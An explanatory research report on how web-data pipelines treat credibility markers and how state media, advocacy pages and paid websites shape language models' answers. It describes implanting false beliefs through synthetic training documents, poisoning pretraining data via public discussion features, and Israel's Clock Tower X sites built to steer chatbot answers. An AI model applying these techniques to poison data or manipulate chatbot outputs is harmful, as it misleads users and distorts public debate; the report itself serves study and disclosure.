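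C4, an older dataset, could lose the badge and keep the disclosure. It uses Common Crawl's own text, boilerplate included, and deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. The badge and byline have no full stop, but the disclosure is a complete sentence. FineWeb left out this filter because it removed about 30% of all tokens, but adopted C4's others. One of those deletes lines about cookie policies, so it would also delete a disclosure on the same line as a cookie notice.

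FineWeb also removes near-copies of pages. Its software splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and condenses them into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if they agree on all eight numbers in any group. If s is the share of five-word runs that two pages have in common, the probability of this is:

P(duplicates) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The software has an over 99% chance of matching two pages as duplicates if they share 90% of their runs, 77% if they share 75%, and 5% if they share half. If forty sites reprint Tillbrook's article word for word but without the badge, the software keeps one of the 41 copies at random, so the version with the badge has a 1 in 41 chance of surviving. If they rewrite the article instead, all 41 versions can stay. The 90,000 figure then appears 41 times in the training text, with a badge beside it at most once.

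FineWeb removes duplicates separately within each of 96 snapshots of the web, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times. Penedo and colleagues also tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, but this barely improved their models. DCLM adapts a method that removes repeated paragraphs as well as repeated pages. If every page on Tillbrook's site carries the same disclosure, removing repeated paragraphs could delete most copies of it, even where the extractor kept them.

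The table shows what probably happens to each part of the page, inferred from how the tools work. The results would also depend on the site's design.

| Part of the page | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logo | Lost | Lost |
| schema.org labels | Lost | Lost |
| .org address | Stored separately from the text | Stored separately from the text |
| Badge | Lost if an image, probably lost if text | Lost if an image, may survive if text |
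| Byline | May survive | May survive |
| References | May survive | May survive |
| Funding disclosure | Probably lost | May survive |
| Institute's name within the article | Survives | Survives |

A credibility marker is therefore most likely to survive if it is inside a sentence. If the article says that "researchers at the Tillbrook Institute for Wage Research estimated" the job losses, the name and the research language will stay with the claim as long as the article is kept.

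### Quality filters and polished writing

Developers often filter pages further with a classifier, a small program that scores each page's quality. To create a subset called FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told Llama to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

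The subset has a larger share of pages about education and about history, culture and politics than FineWeb does, and a smaller share about business, finance and law. A page on the minimum wage could fall under either politics or business.

DCLM's classifier learned what good text looks like from a collection of instructions with model answers and from popular posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. DCLM keeps the 10% of pages that score highest. A clearly written advocacy page that explains what a $20 minimum wage would do might score well because it resembles these examples.

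Li, Fang and colleagues also tested a filter based on PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it and so comes closer to measuring reputation. Models trained on the top 20% of pages by PageRank scored 26.1 on a set of standard tests, compared with 27.5 for models trained without such a filter. A classifier like the one DCLM uses, which selects pages by their wording, raised the score to 30.2. But the tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show whether the filter lets in more one-sided claims on contested questions.

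The best evidence on whose writing these filters favour concerns GPT-3's filter, which selected for pages resembling Wikipedia, books or pages linked from Reddit. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt this filter and applied it to a new set of American texts. The rebuilt filter gave higher scores to writers from cities, from areas with more education and higher house prices, and from larger schools. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, notes that these filters' measure of quality does not match other standards, such as whether a text is true.

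It is less clear that the filters favour institutions. *AboutMe* (2024), which used websites' descriptions of themselves to study whose pages get filtered out, hypothesised that organisations would score higher than individuals because they can afford editors. But organisations also dominate some of the lowest-scoring topics, such as online shops. Even two filters that both learned from Wikipedia had a correlation of only 0.38 between their rankings of pages. An advocacy institute with good writers probably has an advantage over a campaigner with a blog, but the advantage comes from its prose rather than the word "Institute" in its name.

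### An experiment with reliable and unreliable tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn which source to believe from nothing but ordinary training. Their main model was Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used facts about 4,000 famous people and trained the model in two stages:

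1. *Hiding the names.* The researchers replaced names with random strings, or aliases. Cleopatra might become "xyz".
2. *Adding tagged definitions.* A definition states which person an alias stands for, and starts with one of two tags. The tags are random strings of six characters, so they mean nothing to the model at first.
3. *Making one tag reliable.* The first stage of training also included questions and answers about the aliases. When a definition with the reliable tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. When a definition with the unreliable tag said that abc was Socrates, the answers described someone else, who might have lived in the United Kingdom.
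4. *Introducing new people.* In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases with the same two tags. There were no questions or answers, so nothing in this stage showed which definitions to believe.
5. *Testing.* The researchers asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition, whichever tag the definition had.

The model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as "small but significant" and show its size only in charts, which average 20 runs with different random strings. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the content of those tagged reliable more when answering questions. The gap was wider on direct questions about who an alias was.

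The researchers also gave some of the new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. The model did better on the direct questions with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag gave better results when they combined the two stages into one. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. If badges worked like this, a page with no badge could be as convincing as a page with one.

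The researchers also varied how often the tags were right. When each tag was right for only half of the people, the model treated the two tags alike. The difference in how it treated them grew as the tags became more accurate. At 95% accuracy, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted those wrong definitions.

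The effect was clearest when the tag came before the person's name. When the tag came last, the effect was weaker on ordinary questions and absent on direct ones. A model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a label at the end can't directly change how the model processes the claim. If the same is true of whole pages, a badge near the headline is more likely to have an effect than a disclosure in the footer.

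In the Pythia models, the effect first appeared at about one billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 7B and an image-recognition model, and with a second set of facts about books and films. The results were harder to interpret in T5, which has a different design. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that all their datasets were artificial and that they had not reproduced the effect with the kind of text developers use for pretraining.

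### Why the tags might work

The researchers suggest two mechanisms, and both could be right. In the first, each batch of training examples nudges the model's weights in the direction that would reduce errors on that batch. Training tends to settle on weights for which different batches produce similar nudges. In the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag also helps the model answer questions about that person, so the nudges from the definition and the questions come to point the same way. A new definition with the same tag then shifts the model's answers further.

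Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that these nudges were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag. The tag effect also weakened when they trained on larger batches, as this explanation predicts. However, larger batches made the model worse at everything, so this result isn't decisive.

The second possible mechanism is selective retrieval from memory. The model may store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag and learn to draw mainly on those with the reliable tag. In one version of this idea, the model identifies a definition's tag while answering. The researchers tested for this by applying linear probes to the model's internal activity. With the usual word order, the probes could not detect which tag an alias had come with, so this version seems unlikely.

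According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the idea that the model learned that one tag means "true" and the other "false" is a useful but incomplete explanation, because nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for acting on a tag's meaning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a similar explanation, in which the model infers a source's reliability because it would explain the training data.

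A smaller test shows that a tag's meaning can have only a weak effect. The researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the two tags, so the definitions were plain English statements about who an alias was or was not. The model absorbed the "is" statements better when tested with direct questions, but the wording made no difference on questions about details such as the person's country.

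### Web addresses before the text

FineWeb and DCLM store each page's address separately from its text, but developers can add it to the text before training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed each page's domain name, such as Wikipedia's, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% used the text alone, because models trained only on text with domain names did worse when the names were missing.

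*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on text with full URLs needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels in the same position made no noticeable difference.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores do speed up training if they are finely graded, although combining them with addresses brought no further gain. The earlier failure of a quality score to help is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that models benefit from knowing which pages to believe.

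*Beyond URLs* also put labels after the text. With some of these labels, a model trained on 80 billion tokens matched the ordinary model trained on 100 billion. A model that reads from left to right has already processed the whole page when it reaches such a label, so the label can't have affected how much weight it gave the page as it read. More likely, predicting the label teaches the model to sort pages by type.

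An earlier experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li is somewhat related to this debate. They put a fixed string in front of useful training documents and found that the model answered questions about those documents better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" in that experiment depended on how many documents covered the same subject, not on whether they agreed with other evidence. The string marked documents as worth remembering, so it could help a model remember either an encyclopedia or a well-organised propaganda site.

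The work on web addresses shows that they help models sort knowledge, but not that models learn which sites to trust. The tests measured general ability and never included conflicting claims from two sites. A random code for each website could in principle do the same sorting, since it would also group the site's pages together. Testing for trust would require an experiment like Krasheninnikov's, in which some domains carry accurate claims, others carry false ones, and both then carry new claims.

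Models seem to learn reputations for news outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied models that process both images and text and found that they treat eight outlets as differing in credibility. These differences correlate with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, although some outlets don't fit the pattern and the ratings are disputed. A model could have learned these reputations from what people write about each outlet, without comparing the outlet's stories with other evidence. In that case, it would have little basis for judging the reliability of an institute that nobody writes about.

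### Documents labelled as false

If models learned from labels as a careful reader does, a clear warning should stop them from absorbing a false claim. Slocum and colleagues tested this on the synthetic documents they used to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They began every document with a warning that it had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". In another version, they also used the warning to summarise the false story and identify which parts were untrue.

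The warnings reduced belief only in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. They had little or no effect on more plausible falsehoods, such as a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Calling each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" didn't help either. The model easily spotted the warning when researchers showed it a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, so again, recognising a label in a prompt did not guarantee that the label would affect what the model came to believe.

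The warnings came before the claims, so word order can't explain why they failed. They were also in plain English, which the model already understood. They may have failed because training rewards a model for predicting the rest of the document, and the details of the false story help with that whether or not the story is true. The number of documents may also have mattered, since each one repeated the claim.

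Labeling claims as false did work when Slocum and colleagues put the label in a system prompt. They trained the model on conversations in which the prompt also told it to pretend the claims were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer asserted the claims. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of an article, where it prevented belief in the most implausible claims but only weakened belief in the others.

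These results suggest that a short funding disclosure would do little to stop a model from absorbing the 90,000 figure, even if the disclosure survived text extraction. A disclosure is far milder than a statement that the page is false, and a forecast of job losses is much more plausible than a new law of gravity. But a disclosure on a handful of pages might matter more than a warning on 40,000 documents, because it would have less repetition to counteract.

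### Whether a badge could become a reliability tag

Slocum and colleagues also ran the closest existing test of credibility markers in training. They rewrote their documents to mention real, well-known people and institutions, fictional but believable ones, or none at all. The model believed the false facts to about the same degree in every case. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, and the largest drop came on a test in which the model had to judge technical text.

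Llama 3.3 had ample opportunity during pretraining to learn that claims from well-known institutions tend to be right. If it had learned this, documents that named such institutions should have been more persuasive. The result counts against the idea that institutional names already work as strong reliability tags.

The credibility test may have missed a weaker effect. Belief usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for plausible claims it was already high at 10,000. The test used the full set of documents, so belief may already have been too high for a famous name to raise it much. It also included no documents that argued the opposite side. Krasheninnikov's tags had an effect when the model had far less text about each person. A fairer test for the Tillbrook case would use a few hundred documents on each side of a question and put the famous names on only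 one side.

A badge can work like Krasheninnikov's reliable tag only if it predicted accuracy in the model's training text. In the first section's invented example, where badges are almost as common on advocacy pages as on reliable ones, 55% of the pages with a badge are reliable. If we treat a page's reliability as the accuracy of its claims, the badge is like a tag that is right 55% of the time. In the experiment, the tag's effect vanished when it was right 50% of the time. In the version of the example where few advocacy pages have the badge, 92% of the pages with a badge are reliable, which is close to the level at which the tag outweighed the evidence.

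A model is therefore unlikely to learn much from a badge that any publisher can copy, and will learn even less from one that text extraction usually deletes. It is more likely to learn from names and phrases within sentences. A national statistics office's name, for example, probably appears beside many figures that other pages confirm, and a model might then give more credence to a new institute with a similar name. That would fit Schuster and colleagues' finding that models favour invented government agencies and newspapers over individuals, though the preference could also come from what people write about governments and the press.

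"Accuracy" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. The reliable definitions in the experiment were those that agreed with the other training text, which was all the model had to check them against. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread misinformation, such as a popular conspiracy theory, could provide the same kind of agreement. If a hundred sites repeated Tillbrook's claims in different words, its name would usually appear beside statements that other training text supported. A model could then learn to trust the institute even if none of its estimates had come true.

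## State media and partisan text in training data

Governments publish far more text than any advocacy group can, and much of it is free to copy, so it ends up in the web pages used to train language models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained an open model on news that the Chinese state had scripted, and the model's answers about Chinese politics became more favourable to the government. No study has yet separated the effect of official branding from the effects of volume and wording.

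### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Suppose a chatbot with search switched off says that a $20 minimum wage would cost the state about 90,000 jobs. To find out whether a set of documents caused this answer, researchers would ideally train the model with those documents and again without them, then compare the answers:

effect of D = E[f(C)] − E[f(C without D)]

C is the full training text and D is the set of documents. The function f scores the answers of a model trained on a given text, for example by the percentage that state the 90,000 figure as fact. E is the average over several training runs, because two runs on the same text can produce slightly different models. If the percentage were, hypothetically, 30% with Tillbrook's pages and 28% without them, the pages would account for 2 percentage points.

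The result depends on what D includes. If forty sites have copied the figure, removing only Tillbrook's own pages may change little, because the model would still learn the claim from the copies. Removing the copies too might lower the percentage to 5%.

Companies seldom release their training text, and training many large models from scratch on different mixes of text would cost too much. Researchers therefore use substitutes:

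- *Influence estimates.* These methods use the small change that each document makes to a model's weights to predict how an answer would differ if one document had counted a little more or less. They avoid retraining, but they require the model's weights and its training text. They are approximations that work best for small changes, so they can point to likely causes but can't prove what removing a large set of documents would do.
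- *Text matching.* Software searches the training text for passages from a known source. If the training text is secret, researchers can check whether the model completes distinctive phrases from that source. A match suggests that the model saw the wording, but not that the wording changed any answer.
- *Further training.* Researchers train a finished model on chosen documents and compare its answers with those of a copy that didn't read them. This shows cause in that model. But the model reads the documents last and in a concentrated dose, which may give them more influence than they would have in ordinary pretraining.

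### Six studies of state media

Waight and colleagues' paper, published in *Nature*, combines text matching and further training with tests of commercial models.

| Study | Question | Does it show cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does open training data contain text from Chinese state media? | No, only that the text is there |
| 2 | Have commercial models memorised such text? | No, only that they probably saw it |
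| 3 | Does training on it change a model's answers? | Yes, in the open models tested |
| 4 | Do commercial models favour China more when asked in Chinese? | Only that the language of the question matters |
| 5 | Does this also happen with real users' questions? | Only that the language of the question matters |
| 6 | Do other countries with little press freedom show the same pattern? | No, only a correlation |

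The team collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both kinds "state-coordinated media".

They then looked for this text in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences to score at least 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Research assistants checked a sample of matches and judged that in at least 85.6% of them, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source.

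About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate ranged from 3.3% to 24% among documents with political keywords, but was close to the overall rate for documents on football and the weather. The same search for Chinese Wikipedia articles matched only 0.13% of CulturaX documents.

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The true share is probably higher because the researchers' list of official sites was incomplete, but state wording spreads well beyond official pages. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most of the matching documents reproduced passages rather than whole articles.

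People can also plant text on sites they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that public discussion features on websites are a feasible way to do this.

Waight and colleagues gave five commercial GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was a near copy of the real ending. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The openings of the state phrases had a wider range of endings in CulturaX than those of the common phrases, so the state phrases were not simply easier to guess.

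*Memorization Evidence*, a web page by the same team, repeats the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and reports higher rates. Part of the increase may come from changes in the method. The new scoring accepts the ending anywhere in the reply, and the newer models could write replies four times as long, so they had more chances to match.

### What further training changed

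The third study is the only one that shows state text changing a model's answers. The researchers used Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and trained separate copies on three sets of documents:

- *Scripted news.* The central government had directed newspapers to print these articles.
- *Other state-controlled news.* These articles matched the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length.
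- *Ordinary Chinese web pages.* These came from CulturaX and matched the scripted articles in length. The researchers had removed pages that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples. They then trained every copy to follow instructions, almost all of them in English, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a copy not trained on the Chinese documents. A score of 50% would mean no difference. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the score was almost 80%. The other two sets also raised the score, but by less.

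The original model described China as an autocracy. The copy trained on scripted news output "China is a democratic country". The copy trained on other state-controlled news described China as not an autocracy but a hybrid system. The copy trained on ordinary web pages still described China as an autocracy.

The 80% figure is the share of answers that became more favourable. It doesn't measure how much they changed, so slight changes to most answers would produce the same score as large ones. However, scripted news also had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated each answer separately.

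Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. The effect was smaller when the instruction training was in Chinese, so commercial developers' later training might weaken it too.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their models on the state's text last, which probably increased its influence. To save computing power, they also updated only a small set of added weights. They say the experiment illustrates a plausible mechanism, but they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

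### Commercial models in different languages

If state media affect commercial models, questions in Chinese should get answers more favourable to China than the same questions in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into a single language to hide the original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the average was 52.8%, though some questions leaned towards the Chinese answer and others towards the English one.

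When a language model was the judge, the rate for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The team found the same tendency with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) supports the finding with 36,000 prompts about American and Chinese political issues. On China-related issues, the language of the prompt mattered more than whether the model came from the United States or China.

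These tests show that language affects the answer, but not why. State media could be responsible, but ordinary Chinese writers may also describe their country more favourably than English-language writers do. Censorship could have the same effect by removing criticism. Developers' later training may also work differently in each language.

The sixth study extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers used 4,941 prompts and compared answers in that language with answers in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its own language tended to be towards its government. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it wasn't just a general tendency towards praise.

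Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. This is persuasive if control includes censorship, but less so as a claim about the state's own articles, because a model could also learn a favourable view from the absence of criticism. In that case, the favourable view would not come from the articles themselves or their official branding.

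The researchers' smaller test on countries' vaccine schedules suggests that other institutions can influence models in a similar way. The mechanism is therefore not specific to propaganda and may also benefit accurate public health information.

### State media in 114 languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much of FineWeb and FineWeb2 comes from state media. They took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of the media, and extracted every page from the outlets' websites. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million.

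"State media" here includes both editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. A high share of state media therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high share of propaganda. The last column of this table multiplies the other two to estimate how much of each language's web text comes from controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | All pages from controlled outlets |
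|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages therefore rose much less, from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The latest jump in their share of state media pages came mainly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers.

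The researchers also applied 2025 ratings to every year. This affects the American figures, because the database reclassified the agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%.

State media make up 0.2% of Chinese pages in this dataset, compared with the 1.64% that matched state-coordinated text in CulturaX. Li and colleagues counted pages by web address, which misses state text copied onto other sites. That probably explains part of the gap, though the datasets and definitions also differ.

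One side of a dispute can also supply far more text than the other. The team found 215,984 English-language articles on all subjects from Russian-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian-controlled ones. The Russian articles covered international news broadly, while the Ukrainian ones concentrated on Ukraine. A Russian article says that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one says that Russia annexed it. On most Crimea-related topics, at least 95% of the factual statements the team extracted came from Russian outlets.

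The team also tested retrieval, using 720 questions about which country a disputed territory belongs to. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, articles from the claimant countries' state media. Retrieving one country's media moved answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. Retrieving articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages.

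Li and colleagues also report that state media made answers less factual in 8 of 16 settings, whereas retrieving Wikipedia made them more factual in 7 of 8. However, they define factuality as agreement with Wikipedia, which gives Wikipedia an advantage. They also didn't compare the same articles with and without the outlet's name, so the results can't establish whether the models responded to the source or only to the text.

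### Left- and right-leaning documents

Partisan text from ordinary publishers can affect training similarly. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the English training text of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When tested on news articles labelled by people, this method correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may undercount left-leaning text.

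Between 4.5% and 6.2% of pretraining documents leaned left or right, with 1.7 to 2.6 times as many leaning left as right. The two datasets for OLMo 3's later training had less political text but higher left-to-right ratios, at 4.5 and 6.3.

The researchers then measured the documents' stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters compare parties. They put each statement to the models in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version.

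The models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their training text. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and Pythia's, at 0.66, was not statistically significant. The stances in the four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. OLMo 3's answers would therefore probably correlate well with Falcon 2's training text too, although the researchers chose models whose training text doesn't overlap. Ceron and colleagues state that their results don't show that the training text caused the models' stances. Because the datasets are so similar, a model's stance also can't be traced to a particular dataset, let alone to a type of page.

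*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, an older web dataset. Because readers disagree about what counts as slanted, the study had language models rate documents while role-playing people with different political views. The text leaned left on social topics such as gender equality and abortion rights, but was fairly balanced on economic ones.

The researchers also compared C4's stances with models' answers and ran fine-tuning tests, and conclude that bias in web text can carry over to models. According to OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a commercial summary of the paper, the correlation was 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, but the Gemma correlation was not statistically significant.

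Neither study counted advocacy pages. A left-leaning document could be a party's press release, a newspaper column or a forum post. A model's stance is also distinct from its beliefs about disputed facts. For example, its answers could favor a higher minimum wage while describing the number of jobs at risk as uncertain.

### Branding and volume

State media text is plentiful, repetitive, and professionally written, and it often carries an official name. Any of these features could influence a model. None of these studies isolated the effect of the name by training copies of a model on the same articles with and without it. Repeating that comparison with different numbers of articles would show whether the name matters more when there is less text.

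The further-training experiment used equal amounts of scripted and other state-controlled news, so volume can't explain why scripted news had more effect. Branding probably can't either, because both kinds of article ran in ordinary newspapers. The difference more likely came from the articles' content and wording. The researchers removed duplicate articles, but official phrases can still recur across otherwise different articles.

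Other findings suggest that state text doesn't need official branding to influence a model. Most of the matching documents in CulturaX came from sites that aren't known to be official, although the copied text could still have included a phrase such as "Xinhua reported". Slocum and colleagues found that false documents were no more convincing to models in training when they named famous institutions.

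*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) further trained two older models on partisan news and social media. Most of the political shifts were small. Social media posts changed the social values score of one model, RoBERTa, by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news articles. News is more polished and has better-known publishers, so this is slight evidence against the importance of polish and publisher recognition, but the two kinds of text also differ in many other ways.

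In live search, by contrast, *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that AI systems cite state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. The comparison accounts for audience size but not for access. State outlets often have no paywall, and independent publishers increasingly block crawlers, so AI systems may cite state media more because it is easier to access.

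Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording and writes in a language with little other training text. The Tillbrook Institute could meet only the second condition by itself. Its claims would appear alongside a great deal of other English writing on the minimum wage, whereas the scripted news was used to train a model that had hardly any Chinese in its earlier training data. Tillbrook could make up some of the difference by getting other sites to copy its wording.

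## The Clock Tower X websites and other state-funded pages written for chatbots

A government can also pay for new websites that chatbots may find when they search. In the best-documented case, Israel hired an American company, Clock Tower X, under a contract that included influencing chatbots' answers. Journalists have since found several chatbots citing the company's websites, and Perplexity gave a one-word answer that agreed with the site it listed first among its sources. Nobody has shown that the websites caused that answer or changed any model. The sites have a brand that looks independent, which should make a reader trust them more, and a footer that names the government behind them, which should make a reader trust them less.

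### From $6 million to $46.5 million

Clock Tower X belongs to Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. Israel hired the company in September 2025 through Havas, a French advertising group already working for the Israeli foreign ministry. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, reported that the contract's stated aim was to combat antisemitism and that at least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok. In the contract, the company also promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the type of model behind ChatGPT, so this presumably means getting chatbots to describe Israel in terms its government prefers.

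The first stage was worth $6 million and ran to the end of 2025, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025). NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza* (2026) gives the later stages as $9 million from December 2025 and seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October 2026:

6 + 9 + (7 × 4.5) = $46.5 million

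Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza* reported this total in July 2026. The total covers the whole campaign, including advertising, text messages and content for a conservative Christian radio network where Parscale is an executive, so only part of it can have paid for websites written for chatbots.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, from April 2026, describes how the team designed the sites. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built a simulated AI platform and tested whether it picked up the sites' content. The platform favoured pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation. Wan and colleagues found that references and a neutral tone had little effect on which page a model's answer agreed with after the model had read it, whereas Market Brew tested whether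 a page would be picked up in the first place. Its founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade AI systems directly, and described the work as "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of" the conversation.

### Separate brands, one footer

Axios counted nine websites in April 2026 and Drop Site News ten in July. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging* counted at least eleven a few weeks into that year's war with Iran, including a new one, Truth About Iran.

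Each site has its own name and purpose. Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, Justorium covers law, and Paxpoint promotes Israel's "commitment to peace and coexistence". Cognitura calls itself a "research and education platform" on how radical groups recruit members. Fact Signal and Feeding You Fiction present themselves as fact-checkers. A visitor who came across three of these sites could easily take them for three organisations that agree.

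The footer is required by the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a US law that makes people who do political work for foreign governments register with the Justice Department and label what they distribute. In February 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a copy of an Allyvia page that argues for a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel. Links marked "About", "Get Involved" and "Media Inquiries" appear below the article, followed by a copyright line for Allyvia.org. The last lines name Clock Tower X as the distributor, acting "on behalf of the State of Israel", and refer readers to the Justice Department for more information.

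This disclosure is much plainer than Tillbrook's, which mentions only "support" from a trade group. But it is in the same place, so a search tool that passes on a short excerpt is likely to leave it out.

### What the chatbots cited and disclosed

Reporters at three outlets tested whether the sites reached chatbots' answers.

| Test | What the reporters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner, early in the Iran war | Prompts intended to bring up the sites | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cited none of them |
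| Axios, April 2026 | Israel and Hamas, in wording taken from one of the sites | ChatGPT cited none of them |
| Drop Site News, July 2026 | Whether more military cooperation with Israel benefits the US | Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia first |
| Drop Site News, July 2026 | The benefits of technological cooperation with Israel | Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity used the network's sites |
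| Drop Site News, July 2026 | The latest news from Paxpoint | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned Israel's role, but Perplexity and Copilot did not |

Perplexity's "Yes" presents one side of a contested question as settled, as advocates would hope. But Perplexity might have given the same answer from other pages or from what its model learned in training. As NoonPost points out, measuring a site's effect requires asking the same question many times with the site available and again with it blocked, and nobody has published such a comparison. Even that comparison would not separate the effect of the brand from that of the text, since Allyvia is devoted to the subject of the question, and close relevance to the question had the largest effect in Wan's experiment.

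The Paxpoint question is the best evidence on how footers work in practice. The chatbots had an unusually good chance to mention the disclosure because the reporters had named the site. An ordinary user would ask about Israel rather than the site, and the chatbot would have to notice the footer while answering that question. The three chatbots that mentioned Israel's role may also have learned of it from news coverage, which was easy to find by July, whereas a brand with no press coverage would have only its footer to disclose such a role.

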